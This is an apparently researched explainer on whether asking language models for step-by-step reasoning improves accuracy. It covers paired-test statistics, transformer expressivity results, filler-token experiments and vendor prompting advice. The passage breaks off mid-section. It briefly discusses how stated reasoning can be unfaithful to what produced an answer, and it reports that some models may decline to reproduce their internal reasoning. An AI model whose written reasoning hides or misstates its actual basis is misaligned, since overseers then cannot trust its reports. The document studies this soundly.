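# Does asking an AI model for its reasoning make its answers more correct, and what can be checked instead?

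## What is a model's stated reasoning, and how is its effect on correctness measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask a model to show its reasoning, either because they expect a better answer or because they want something they can check. The model's stated reasoning is the steps or reasons it then writes for its answer, whether they come before or after it. A response with no steps before the answer is a direct answer, which is the usual baseline for comparison.

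### Why the order of steps and answer matters

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the whole text so far as input, performs one round of computation on it and outputs one token. That token joins the text, and the next round begins. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "with the new token appended". Nothing but the text passes from one round to the next. (Systems do store intermediate results to save time, but only results that the model could compute again from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in front of a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word before each reset. Whatever that person needs later has to go on the board.

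One round of a model's computation is the same length for hard and easy problems, so a model that must answer at once cannot use more computation on the hard ones. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, therefore trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the model writes the column sums and carries, then 86. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such steps without further training by placing a few worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy on word problems rose sharply in the largest models. They called the steps a chain of thought, and the name is still used. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step".

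Wei and colleagues also tested worked examples that gave the answer first and the reasoning second. With these examples, the models solved about as many grade-school word problems as with no reasoning at all. This is expected from the mechanism, because a model can only add to its text, so steps written after an answer cannot change it. The model can retract the answer and write another, but the second answer then has steps before it.

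### What a user may be looking at

In 2022, users requested a chain of thought, and the model wrote it in its reply before the answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought without being asked, either before every answer or only before those that seem to need one. This text is called a reasoning trace.

Users of commercial models seldom see the trace. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, the company does not expose the raw text but offers an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar summaries. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models return no summary unless the developer opts in. Some open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, return the full trace, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which compares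 eight reasoning models.

A post-hoc explanation is stated reasoning that the model writes after it has given its answer, typically because the user asked why. It can look exactly like a chain of thought. The two are hard to tell apart with a reasoning model, which writes a trace before its reply. The trace may already contain the answer, in which case any steps in the reply explain a finished answer even though they appear before the answer on the screen. The user can't rely on asking for a copy of the trace, since Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply.

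### Correctness, validity and faithfulness

Discussions of stated reasoning often confuse three questions. The first is whether the model gives the right answer more often when it writes out steps. The second is whether the steps are valid, meaning that each one is true and follows from what comes before. The third is whether the steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer.

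Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and the total is 408. The answer is right and the steps are valid. The steps would still be valid if the model had recalled the product from its training data without using them, so their validity doesn't show that the stated reasoning is faithful. The model could also write two false steps, 17 × 4 = 78 and 340 + 78 = 408, and still give the right answer.

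Levy and colleagues describe how a program could compute the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on) but add ten to each one when writing it down. A reader would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which is wrong in every entry, yet the program could subtract the ten each time and continue correctly. A program can therefore use written steps that don't mean what a reader takes them to mean.

Valid reasoning and correct answers tend to go together. In a pilot with a small model, Ku scored reasoning traces from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the official explanations of the test questions. Traces that ended in a right answer averaged 0.89, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 0.47. Since even the traces with wrong answers scored well above zero on average, finding much of a trace sound doesn't show that its answer is right.

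There is another way to gain assurance, which is to ask for an output that one can test without trusting the model at all. A checkable output is one that someone can test against something outside the model, at less cost than solving the problem again. Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is 21. A model could supply these equations with the answer:

1071 = 51 × 21, 462 = 22 × 21, 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071

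The first two equations show that 21 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both also divides 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. Anyone can check the equations by arithmetic, without knowing how the model found them. The check saves no work for numbers this small, because the ordinary method takes only three divisions. But for numbers of several hundred digits, the ordinary method takes hundreds of divisions, while the check still takes four multiplications.

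### Counting the questions that change

Whether reasoning makes answers more correct is the easiest of the three questions to settle by experiment. The experimenter asks the same model a set of questions with known answers twice, once with reasoning and once without. The model usually gets most questions right both times or wrong both times, and these don't help show which condition is better. If it gets b questions right only with reasoning and c right only without, the difference in accuracy over N questions is (b − c)/N.

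McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced the imbalance between b and c. If reasoning made no difference, each of the b + c questions would be equally likely to count toward b or c. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of another's errors and introduces 1 new one. If each of these nine cases were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would be 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or 0.039, just under the customary limit of 0.05.

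Asking the same questions twice also reduces the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The standard formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

Ku applied this design to the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which has multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Users could switch off the thinking phase in two of the eight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Ku ran both on the 77 questions of an official test from April 2025, which is later than the models' training data, and on 1,037 questions from ten older tests.

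| Model | Questions | Right only with thinking | Right only without | Difference (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 77, official test | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5 | 77, official test | 4 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,037, older tests | 33 | 7 | 2.5 | <0.001 |
| – logic | 633 | 28 | 3 | 3.9 | <0.001 |
| – reading | 404 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,037, older tests | 38 | 3 | 3.4 | <0.001 |
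| – logic | 633 | 26 | 2 | 3.8 | <0.001 |
| – reading | 404 | 12 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.003 |

The first two p-values can be checked by hand. The probability that six coins all land on a given side is 0.5⁶, and doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031. The same calculation for GPT-5, with four coins, gives 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. With five or fewer changed questions, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 even if all the changes go the same way, so the GPT-5 result on the official test is weak evidence in either direction. The official test has 77 questions, but if GPT-5's true gap is the one found on the older tests, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 265 by Kotawala's formula.

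The results on the larger set leave little doubt that thinking helped both models, but the apparent benefit for Claude Opus 4 fell from 7.8 points to 2.5. Some drop was to be expected, because a small test gives a statistically significant result only when the gap it happens to show is large. Memorisation might also have reduced the benefit, since the models could have seen the older tests in training and a memorised answer needs no thinking. Ku's argument against memorisation is that each large model did about equally well on both sets. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4 scored 98.7% on the official test and 97.9% on the older ones, and GPT-5 scored 98.7% and 98.8%.

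The gains on logic and reading questions differ clearly only for Claude Opus 4, where nearly all of the gain came from the logic questions. For GPT-5, the two gains differ by about one point, which could easily be due to sampling error.

In a separate experiment, Ku left thinking on and varied the prompt. One version asked for the answer, another prescribed a step-by-step method, and a third demanded only a single letter. None of the eight models showed a significant difference in accuracy among the three prompts on the 1,037 questions. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. So the thinking phase affected these models' accuracy on this test, but asking for visible steps had no significant effect. Users cannot repeat the on/off comparison on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic does not let them turn thinking off on those models.

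### What else differs between the two conditions

A difference in accuracy between answers given with and without reasoning steps measures the effect of those steps only if nothing else differs, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

Someone has to extract the answer from the text before scoring it, and the extraction can fail more often in one condition than in the other. Kojima and colleagues tested a model on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. When they asked for the final answer with a prompt fitted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% with direct answers and 54.8% with a chain of thought, a gain of 42 points. With the plain prompt "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% score is suspicious. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the choice of prompt hardly mattered,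 with a gain of about 30 points for one and 28 for the other.

Scoring errors can also make reasoning look less accurate than it is. When Nye and colleagues had a model trace short Python programs in a scratchpad, it kept writing the result under a different variable name from the one the scoring rule required. Its accuracy was roughly zero under that rule and 26.5% after they changed it, compared with 11% when the model answered directly.

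Truncation also lowers the reasoning condition's score. Thinking uses the same token allowance as the reply, and OpenAI warns that a response can reach its limit before any visible text appears. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. If a scorer counts an empty reply as wrong, it records a shortage of tokens as a failure of reasoning. Liu and Honavar (2026) probably saw this effect in *Thinking Leakage*, when they altered a small model's internal activations to make it reason more. At the strongest setting, its accuracy was 4.0 points below its peak and its responses hit the token limit more often.

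Writing out reasoning also takes more computation, which might explain part of a gain in correctness regardless of what the steps express. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B, a model with a thinking switch, scored 63% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with thinking on, using an average of 11,394 tokens, and 24% with thinking off, using 4,062. Wei and colleagues tested whether computation alone helps by having models write a row of dots in place of the steps, and the models did no better than when they answered directly. This suggests that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from writing steps, at least for 2022 models and rows of dots no longer than an equation. A user who only wants to know whether to turn thinking on doesn't need to know the cause of the gain, though the extra tokens cost money.

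Qwen3-8B was evidently still reasoning with its thinking switched off. It used 4,062 tokens, far more than it needed to write an answer in this competition, where answers are whole numbers of at most three digits.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, studied this behaviour systematically. They took six models, namely three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, and two benchmarks for each of three answer formats: yes/no, multiple choice and open-ended mathematics. They compared six modes. One left thinking on. The others turned it off, or down to "minimal" in the case of Gemini, and then added one of the following:

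- nothing further
- the instruction to think step by step
- permission for a short lead-in but no explanation
- the instruction to answer directly "without any reasoning"
- a reply that already began with "The answer is" (four models only)

For each response, they recorded whether it contained anything besides the answer, how relevant any other text was to the question, and whether that text contained an explicit inference. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether there was an explicit inference, without knowing which model or mode had produced the text. Five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of a sample of 600 responses.

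With thinking off and no further instruction, explicit inference appeared in 5.15% of yes/no responses, 45.57% of multiple-choice responses and 99.69% of open-ended responses. An instruction to answer without any reasoning lowered these rates to 0.12%, 5.39% and 62.00%. It also lowered accuracy on the open-ended tasks by about 15 points but hardly changed accuracy on yes/no questions.

The open-ended benchmarks were all mathematics, so their results couldn't separate the effect of format from that of subject. Lei and colleagues therefore took one set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, rewrote them as yes/no and open-ended questions, and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. Explicit inference appeared in 87% of responses to the original versions, 37% when the model only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the number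 itself. Format therefore matters, but subject seems to matter too, since 37% is far above the 5% for ordinary yes/no questions.

Starting the reply with "The answer is" to force a direct answer cut mean accuracy on open-ended tasks from 83.78% to 32.76%. But the scoring rule counted only the first answer given, so a model that guessed wrong, worked the problem out and corrected itself received no credit. The lower score therefore reflects the accuracy of the models' first guesses more than what they could do in the whole reply.

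In on/off comparisons on open-ended problems, the model very often still writes a shorter chain of thought in its visible reply when reasoning is "off", so the measured gap understates what the steps contribute. This may affect the LSAT result to some degree, since a prompt that simply asks for the answer leaves a model free to explain before it names a letter. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, so a model that gave a bare answer may still have reasoned in a hidden trace.

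Training can shift the baseline further. Developers sometimes train a model with its thinking switched off, so that it answers quickly and still does well. Liu and Honavar examined nine versions of three small models that had improved under such training. When they reversed the internal shift towards thinking mode that training had produced in each version, between 42% and 79% of the improvement disappeared. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If a new version of a model scores higher without thinking than the old one did, it may just be doing more of its thinking in the reply.

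## When does writing out the steps make answers more accurate, and why?

Writing out the steps helps most when an answer depends on intermediate results that each build on the one before. The main reason is that a language model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it has to output a token.

### The limit on a single pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model sends the text up through the stack once. At each position in the text, a layer uses what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. If every operation in a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how long a calculation the model can do in one pass. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94 layers.

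Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer. If the model has d layers and writes T tokens before the answer, the longest possible sequence of dependent operations grows from about d to about d × (T + 1). Only the text carries over, so each step has to produce something short that the next one can use.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, and finally 1 and 3. A model that writes the ball's place after each swap will write 4, 2, 2, 5, 5, and the last number is the answer. Each number depends only on the ball's previous place and the next swap. A hundred swaps would take more steps, but each step would be just as simple.

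A model that must answer at once has to work out the effect of all the swaps in a single pass. It could use fewer layers by working in parallel. One round of computation could find the combined effect of each pair of swaps on the five places, the next could merge the pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, so a deep model could in principle track a great many swaps if its training had taught it this method. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough sequence of swaps would still need more rounds than the model could complete in one pass.

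### What the theorems prove and leave open

Theorists have made this argument precise using idealised models, in which a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The number of gates in the circuits may grow polynomially with the length of the input, and a gate may take a majority vote of its inputs. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer.

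Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains from t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of length n. They write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many, and prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that if a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) can solve a problem in about t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it with about t(n) tokens. The tokens record the machine's moves one by one. The right side means that a transformer with t(n) tokens can't solve anything that needs more memory than about t(n) + log n. The consequences depend on how fast the number of tokens grows:

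| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

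Writing out only a few steps may add little on long problems. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which it would help to have a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the length of the input.

Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer can solve one problem in modular arithmetic with a chain of thought and probably can't solve it without one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result: with T intermediate steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of size T can. The paper's example of what becomes possible when the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input is combining rearrangements of five objects, which is like keeping track of five cups as they are shuffled.

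The advantage over direct answers depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes even the classes of problems solvable in logarithmic memory and in polynomial time as only "believed" to be more powerful than TC⁰.

The theorems also concern what some transformer could do with weights the theorist chooses. They don't show that training would find those weights, a question *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies. The transformers in the proofs are somewhat unusual too. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, for instance, attention is divided equally among only the positions tied for the highest score.

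The theorems also can't settle which everyday questions need written steps, so researchers have to test that by experiment. Multiplying two whole numbers is laborious on paper, but it is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't rule out doing it in one pass. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy without writing any steps, after seeing ten solved examples.

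### Steps as stored results

On this account, the steps help because later computation can use them, whether or not they explain anything to a reader. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the text as the state of a computation, meaning the information needed to continue it. A state only has to support what comes next, not record what has happened as a log does, and many different computations can lead to the same state.

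The text can therefore leave out most of the work. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a sequence of numbers but writes down only every second one, recomputing the missing ones when it needs them. Similarly, a model could write the ball's place after every second swap and still get the right answer. Even a complete list of places wouldn't show how the model worked out each one.

Levy and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for why the text might be more informative than this. Training on an enormous amount of human writing may favour using words in their ordinary sense, and a private code would take extra computation to write and read.

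The steps don't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which repeatedly pass their internal values through the same layers without writing a token. According to results it cites, these models can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. This suggests that the benefit comes more from the repeated computation than from putting it into words.

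### What the early experiments found

Wei and colleagues' 2022 results fit this account. When they added eight worked examples with reasoning to the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems. On single-step problems, scores barely changed or fell.

Writing out the steps improved accuracy only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which gave them wrong intermediate results to work from, and they did worse than when they answered directly.

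Wei and colleagues also had models write only an equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, where models apparently had to write out the reasoning in sentences to get from the word problem to the equation.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a series of coin flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this difference as a success for chain of thought, because writing out the steps takes more computation.

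They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It made little or no difference on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

There are some exceptions to the averages. Sprague and colleagues tested each of the 14 models on 13 datasets outside mathematics and formal logic, and found a significant gain in 59 of the 182 cases. They used a strict significance threshold of 0.00027 to allow for the number of tests. Of the 59 gains, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU Pro, two large collections of exam questions that include mathematics. Most models also improved on StrategyQA, and six improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Questions in both datasets take several steps to answer.

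On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out the steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This is strong evidence that calculation was responsible for the gain, but the equals sign is less useful for deciding when to ask for steps, because it may appear only after the model has started to write them.

Sprague and colleagues also asked which part of the work improves when models write out the steps. Solving a word problem involves planning (turning the story into a formal description) and execution (working out the result). They had models write the plan as a short program, or as logical formulas for logic problems, and then compared three ways of executing it. The model could answer straight from the plan, work through the plan in writing, or pass it to an external program, such as a Python interpreter or a logic solver.

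Models generally had to work through a plan in writing to do well, and having the plan alone didn't account for most of the gain on many of the datasets. The written steps therefore seem to help mainly with carrying out operations and keeping track of the results. The external program did better still in most settings, so for problems that a model can express formally, a tool usually works better than written steps. Code can also serve as a check on the answer.

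### Whether the pattern still holds

Sprague and colleagues studied models that were prompted to write out steps. Training for reasoning models might make the steps useful for more kinds of questions.

Writing out the steps still makes answers much more accurate in mathematics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45.2% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

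Results outside mathematics are more mixed. In Ku's comparison, both models gained nearly 4 points on LSAT logic questions. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that thinking mode made Qwen3-4B substantially more accurate on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and nearly tripled the length of its output. The model's traces combined active reasoning with recalling facts and comparing the options. Some science questions require calculation, so this result doesn't show that thinking helps on questions that test only knowledge.

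In cybersecurity, *CT0* (2026) found that thinking had almost no effect. Two large models attempted 171 subtasks from 40 security challenges, with thinking either off or at maximum effort. The model alias3-max completed 96 subtasks without thinking and 97 with it, and Mistral Large 4 completed 93 both times. alias3-max also completed 13 whole challenges without thinking and 17 with it. But this came from a single run, and even if the 17 included all of the original 13, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. The models also had five iterations for each subtask, so if they could build on their earlier output, they could store results even with thinking off.

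Symbolic tasks don't always benefit from writing out the steps either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters that a short program could do, such as recognising palindromes. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with thinking on and off, and its scores on several of these tasks were already close to perfect.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, still lists arithmetic, symbolic manipulation and logical deduction among the tasks where a chain of thought often helps. But it cites the original 2022 papers for this, so it adds little evidence about current models. Anand and colleagues also warn that gains in this field can come from the prompt, retrieved documents or the structure of a benchmark, which makes progress hard to compare.

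The largest gains still seem to be in mathematics, as Sprague and colleagues found. But the results fit a rule about difficulty better than a rule about subject. Writing out the steps probably helps when a question needs more dependent operations than the model can reliably do in one pass, and that limit varies between models. Without any steps, GPT-4.1 solved 20.2% of Greenblatt's problems, Claude Opus 4 solved 37.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2%. As models get better at answering directly, there are fewer questions on which steps can improve their answers.

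### Could the extra tokens alone explain the gain?

If written steps help only by giving the model extra computation, meaningless text should help just as much. Researchers test this by putting filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so the model can't use it to write down a result.

Older models gained nothing from filler. Wei and colleagues found this in their experiment with dots, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

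Many newer models do answer more accurately with extra text that contains no reasoning. Counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%, and nonsense Latin worked just as well. Repeating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found gains of up to 13 points.

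Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report the largest effects in *Reading Between the Dots*. Adding filler after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31.1% to 61.0% on small systems of equations. Accuracy didn't improve when the filler came before the question.

So extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning, but they don't explain most of the gain from reasoning, at least on Greenblatt's problems. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy there by about 6 points, while written reasoning raised it by 45. The reasoning condition allowed far more tokens than a count to 300, but longer filler didn't close the gap, since accuracy was 50.2% with a count to 3,000. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler couldn't match an ordinary chain of thought.

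The structure of a transformer suggests why. Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom, because the next filler token is the same whatever the model has computed. The longest sequence of dependent operations is therefore still about d, the number of layers. Written steps can lengthen that sequence because the result of each step becomes input for the next.

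Brauer and colleagues found evidence of this inside DeepSeek V3. They used the logit lens, which translates a layer's internal values into the tokens the model would output if it stopped there. The equations had a chain of intermediate values leading to the answer. When the model answered directly, these values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the position of the answer. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to have given the model more room for its usual single pass, which can be enough when the chain is short, as in these equations.

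Even the gain from filler doesn't always come from extra work on the question. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from accessing any earlier text, so the model couldn't use them to work on the problem. Accuracy on multiplication still improved, perhaps because the filler affected how the model distributed its attention. Filler can also lower accuracy. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, whereas repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

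Majority voting is another way to give direct answers more computation. The experimenter samples many direct answers to the same question, using about as many tokens in total as one chain of thought, and takes the most common answer. Sprague and colleagues say a fair comparison would match computation in some such way. Their own figures come from comparisons without this matching, so chain of thought's 0.7-point advantage on non-symbolic tasks might disappear if direct answers had the same amount of computation.

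The large gains in mathematics are harder to explain this way, because voting only helps if the right answer is already the most common one. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 25 answers will be right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 15%. And if it can't follow the swaps and guesses evenly among the five cups, more votes won't make it more likely to find the ball.

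Voting might still beat a long reasoning trace if each vote includes some reasoning. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) reports that Ma and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models did better when a prompt made them skip the thinking phase, given the same number of tokens or the same response time. Such models can still reason in the reply, as *HyperThink* (2026) also notes, so the finding suggests that a long trace can be a poor use of tokens. It doesn't show how direct answers would do on the same budget. The clinical benchmark also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that the thinking phase improved results only on the harder problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

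## When does asking for reasoning make no difference or lower accuracy?

Asking for reasoning usually makes little difference when the model would have reasoned anyway, or when it can find the answer in a single pass. It can lower accuracy when writing out steps leads the model to a worse method than it would otherwise use.

### Asking a model that already reasons

In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of asking for reasoning. They gave eight models the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and ran each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt added "Think step by step." Another told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. The third gave no instruction about reasoning or format.

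Three of the eight were reasoning models. Compared with the direct prompt, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 points for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini Flash 2.5. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of 10 to 20 seconds. Users can't switch off thinking in o3-mini or o4-mini, so both models presumably produced a reasoning trace with either prompt, and the small gains reflect only what the request added to that.

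The other five models had no built-in thinking phase, and asking them for reasoning helped more. Compared with a prompt that forbade reasoning, the request raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, although GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. But many of these models wrote out some steps without being asked, and Meincke and colleagues report that for those models the request made little difference compared with no instruction. Much of the measured gain therefore depends on a comparison with a prompt that most users never write.

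Newer models have replaced all eight of these models. Ku's LSAT comparison, which included GPT-5, also found no significant benefit from prescribing steps, but GPT-5 was already so accurate that a better prompt could barely have improved its score.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials. On this measure, "Think step by step" raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 10.1 points, made no significant difference to GPT-4o's, and significantly lowered the scores of the other three non-reasoning models. Gemini Pro 1.5's score fell by 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions. Among the reasoning models, Gemini Flash 2.5's score fell by 13.1 points, about four times its drop in average accuracy.

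The two measures can move in opposite directions because a perfect record over 25 trials is hard to achieve. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time, it passes all 25 trials with probability p²⁵, which is 78% for p = 0.99 and 28% for p = 0.95.

Suppose a model that answers directly always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Its average accuracy and the share of questions it answers correctly on every attempt are both 50%. With written steps, it gets each of the first 50 right 99% of the time and each of the others right 30% of the time. Its average accuracy rises to 64.5%, but the expected share of questions it answers correctly on every attempt falls to 39%.

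The average is the relevant measure for someone who asks a question once. The stricter measure matters more when a system answers the same kind of question many times and a single error has serious consequences. Scores on the stricter measure also depend on the number of trials. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly would answer every trial correctly 95% of the time with five trials and 37% of the time with a hundred. The questions Gemini Pro 1.5 lost may therefore include many that it still answered correctly almost every time, and taking the most common of several answers would remove most of those errors.

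### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, recommends against asking reasoning models to think step by step. It says that doing so "may not enhance performance (and can sometimes hinder it)".

OpenAI's advice for later models is mainly about users who prescribe the steps themselves. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired result and leaving the method to the model unless the exact path matters. Older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 these instructions can "add noise, narrow the model's search space, or lead to overly mechanical answers". *Using GPT-6* similarly notes that GPT-5.6 can often infer what the user wants without a list of steps.

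In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended asking for a chain of thought on tasks that a person would need to think through, such as complex mathematics. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, now presents this as a fallback for when thinking is off. Anthropic still considers some requests for reasoning useful, and says that a general one such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a hand-written plan. It also recommends asking the model to check its answer against stated criteria, especially in coding and mathematics. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and can check too much if asked to.

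Asking for less reasoning doesn't always work either. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none". Users of these models can only choose how much reasoning they get. OpenAI also warns that a higher setting can make GPT-5.5's output worse when instructions conflict, the stopping point is unclear, or the model has open-ended access to tools. It recommends raising the effort only if tests on the user's own tasks show a gain.

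These recommendations come without figures, so the size of any harm has to come from experiments.

### Tasks on which people do worse when they think in words

Psychologists have found several tasks on which people perform worse when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues adapted six of these tasks to test whether a chain of thought makes models perform worse too.

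Accuracy fell most on a task that used artificial grammars. Each grammar was a small network of nodes joined by lettered arrows, and any path through the network spelled a valid string. The models saw 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new string was also valid. Half of the new strings were valid and the rest were valid strings with one letter changed, so guessing would get 50%. Seven of the eight models tested both with and without a chain of thought did significantly worse with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%.

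Liu and colleagues also report a drop of 36.3 points, but between two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, and o1-preview scored 57.7% with its built-in reasoning. They couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The 23.1 points GPT-4o lost when asked to reason are better evidence.

In the second task, the models saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all matched the same verbal description (age group, eye colour, hair and so on). All six models did worse with a chain of thought, five of them significantly.

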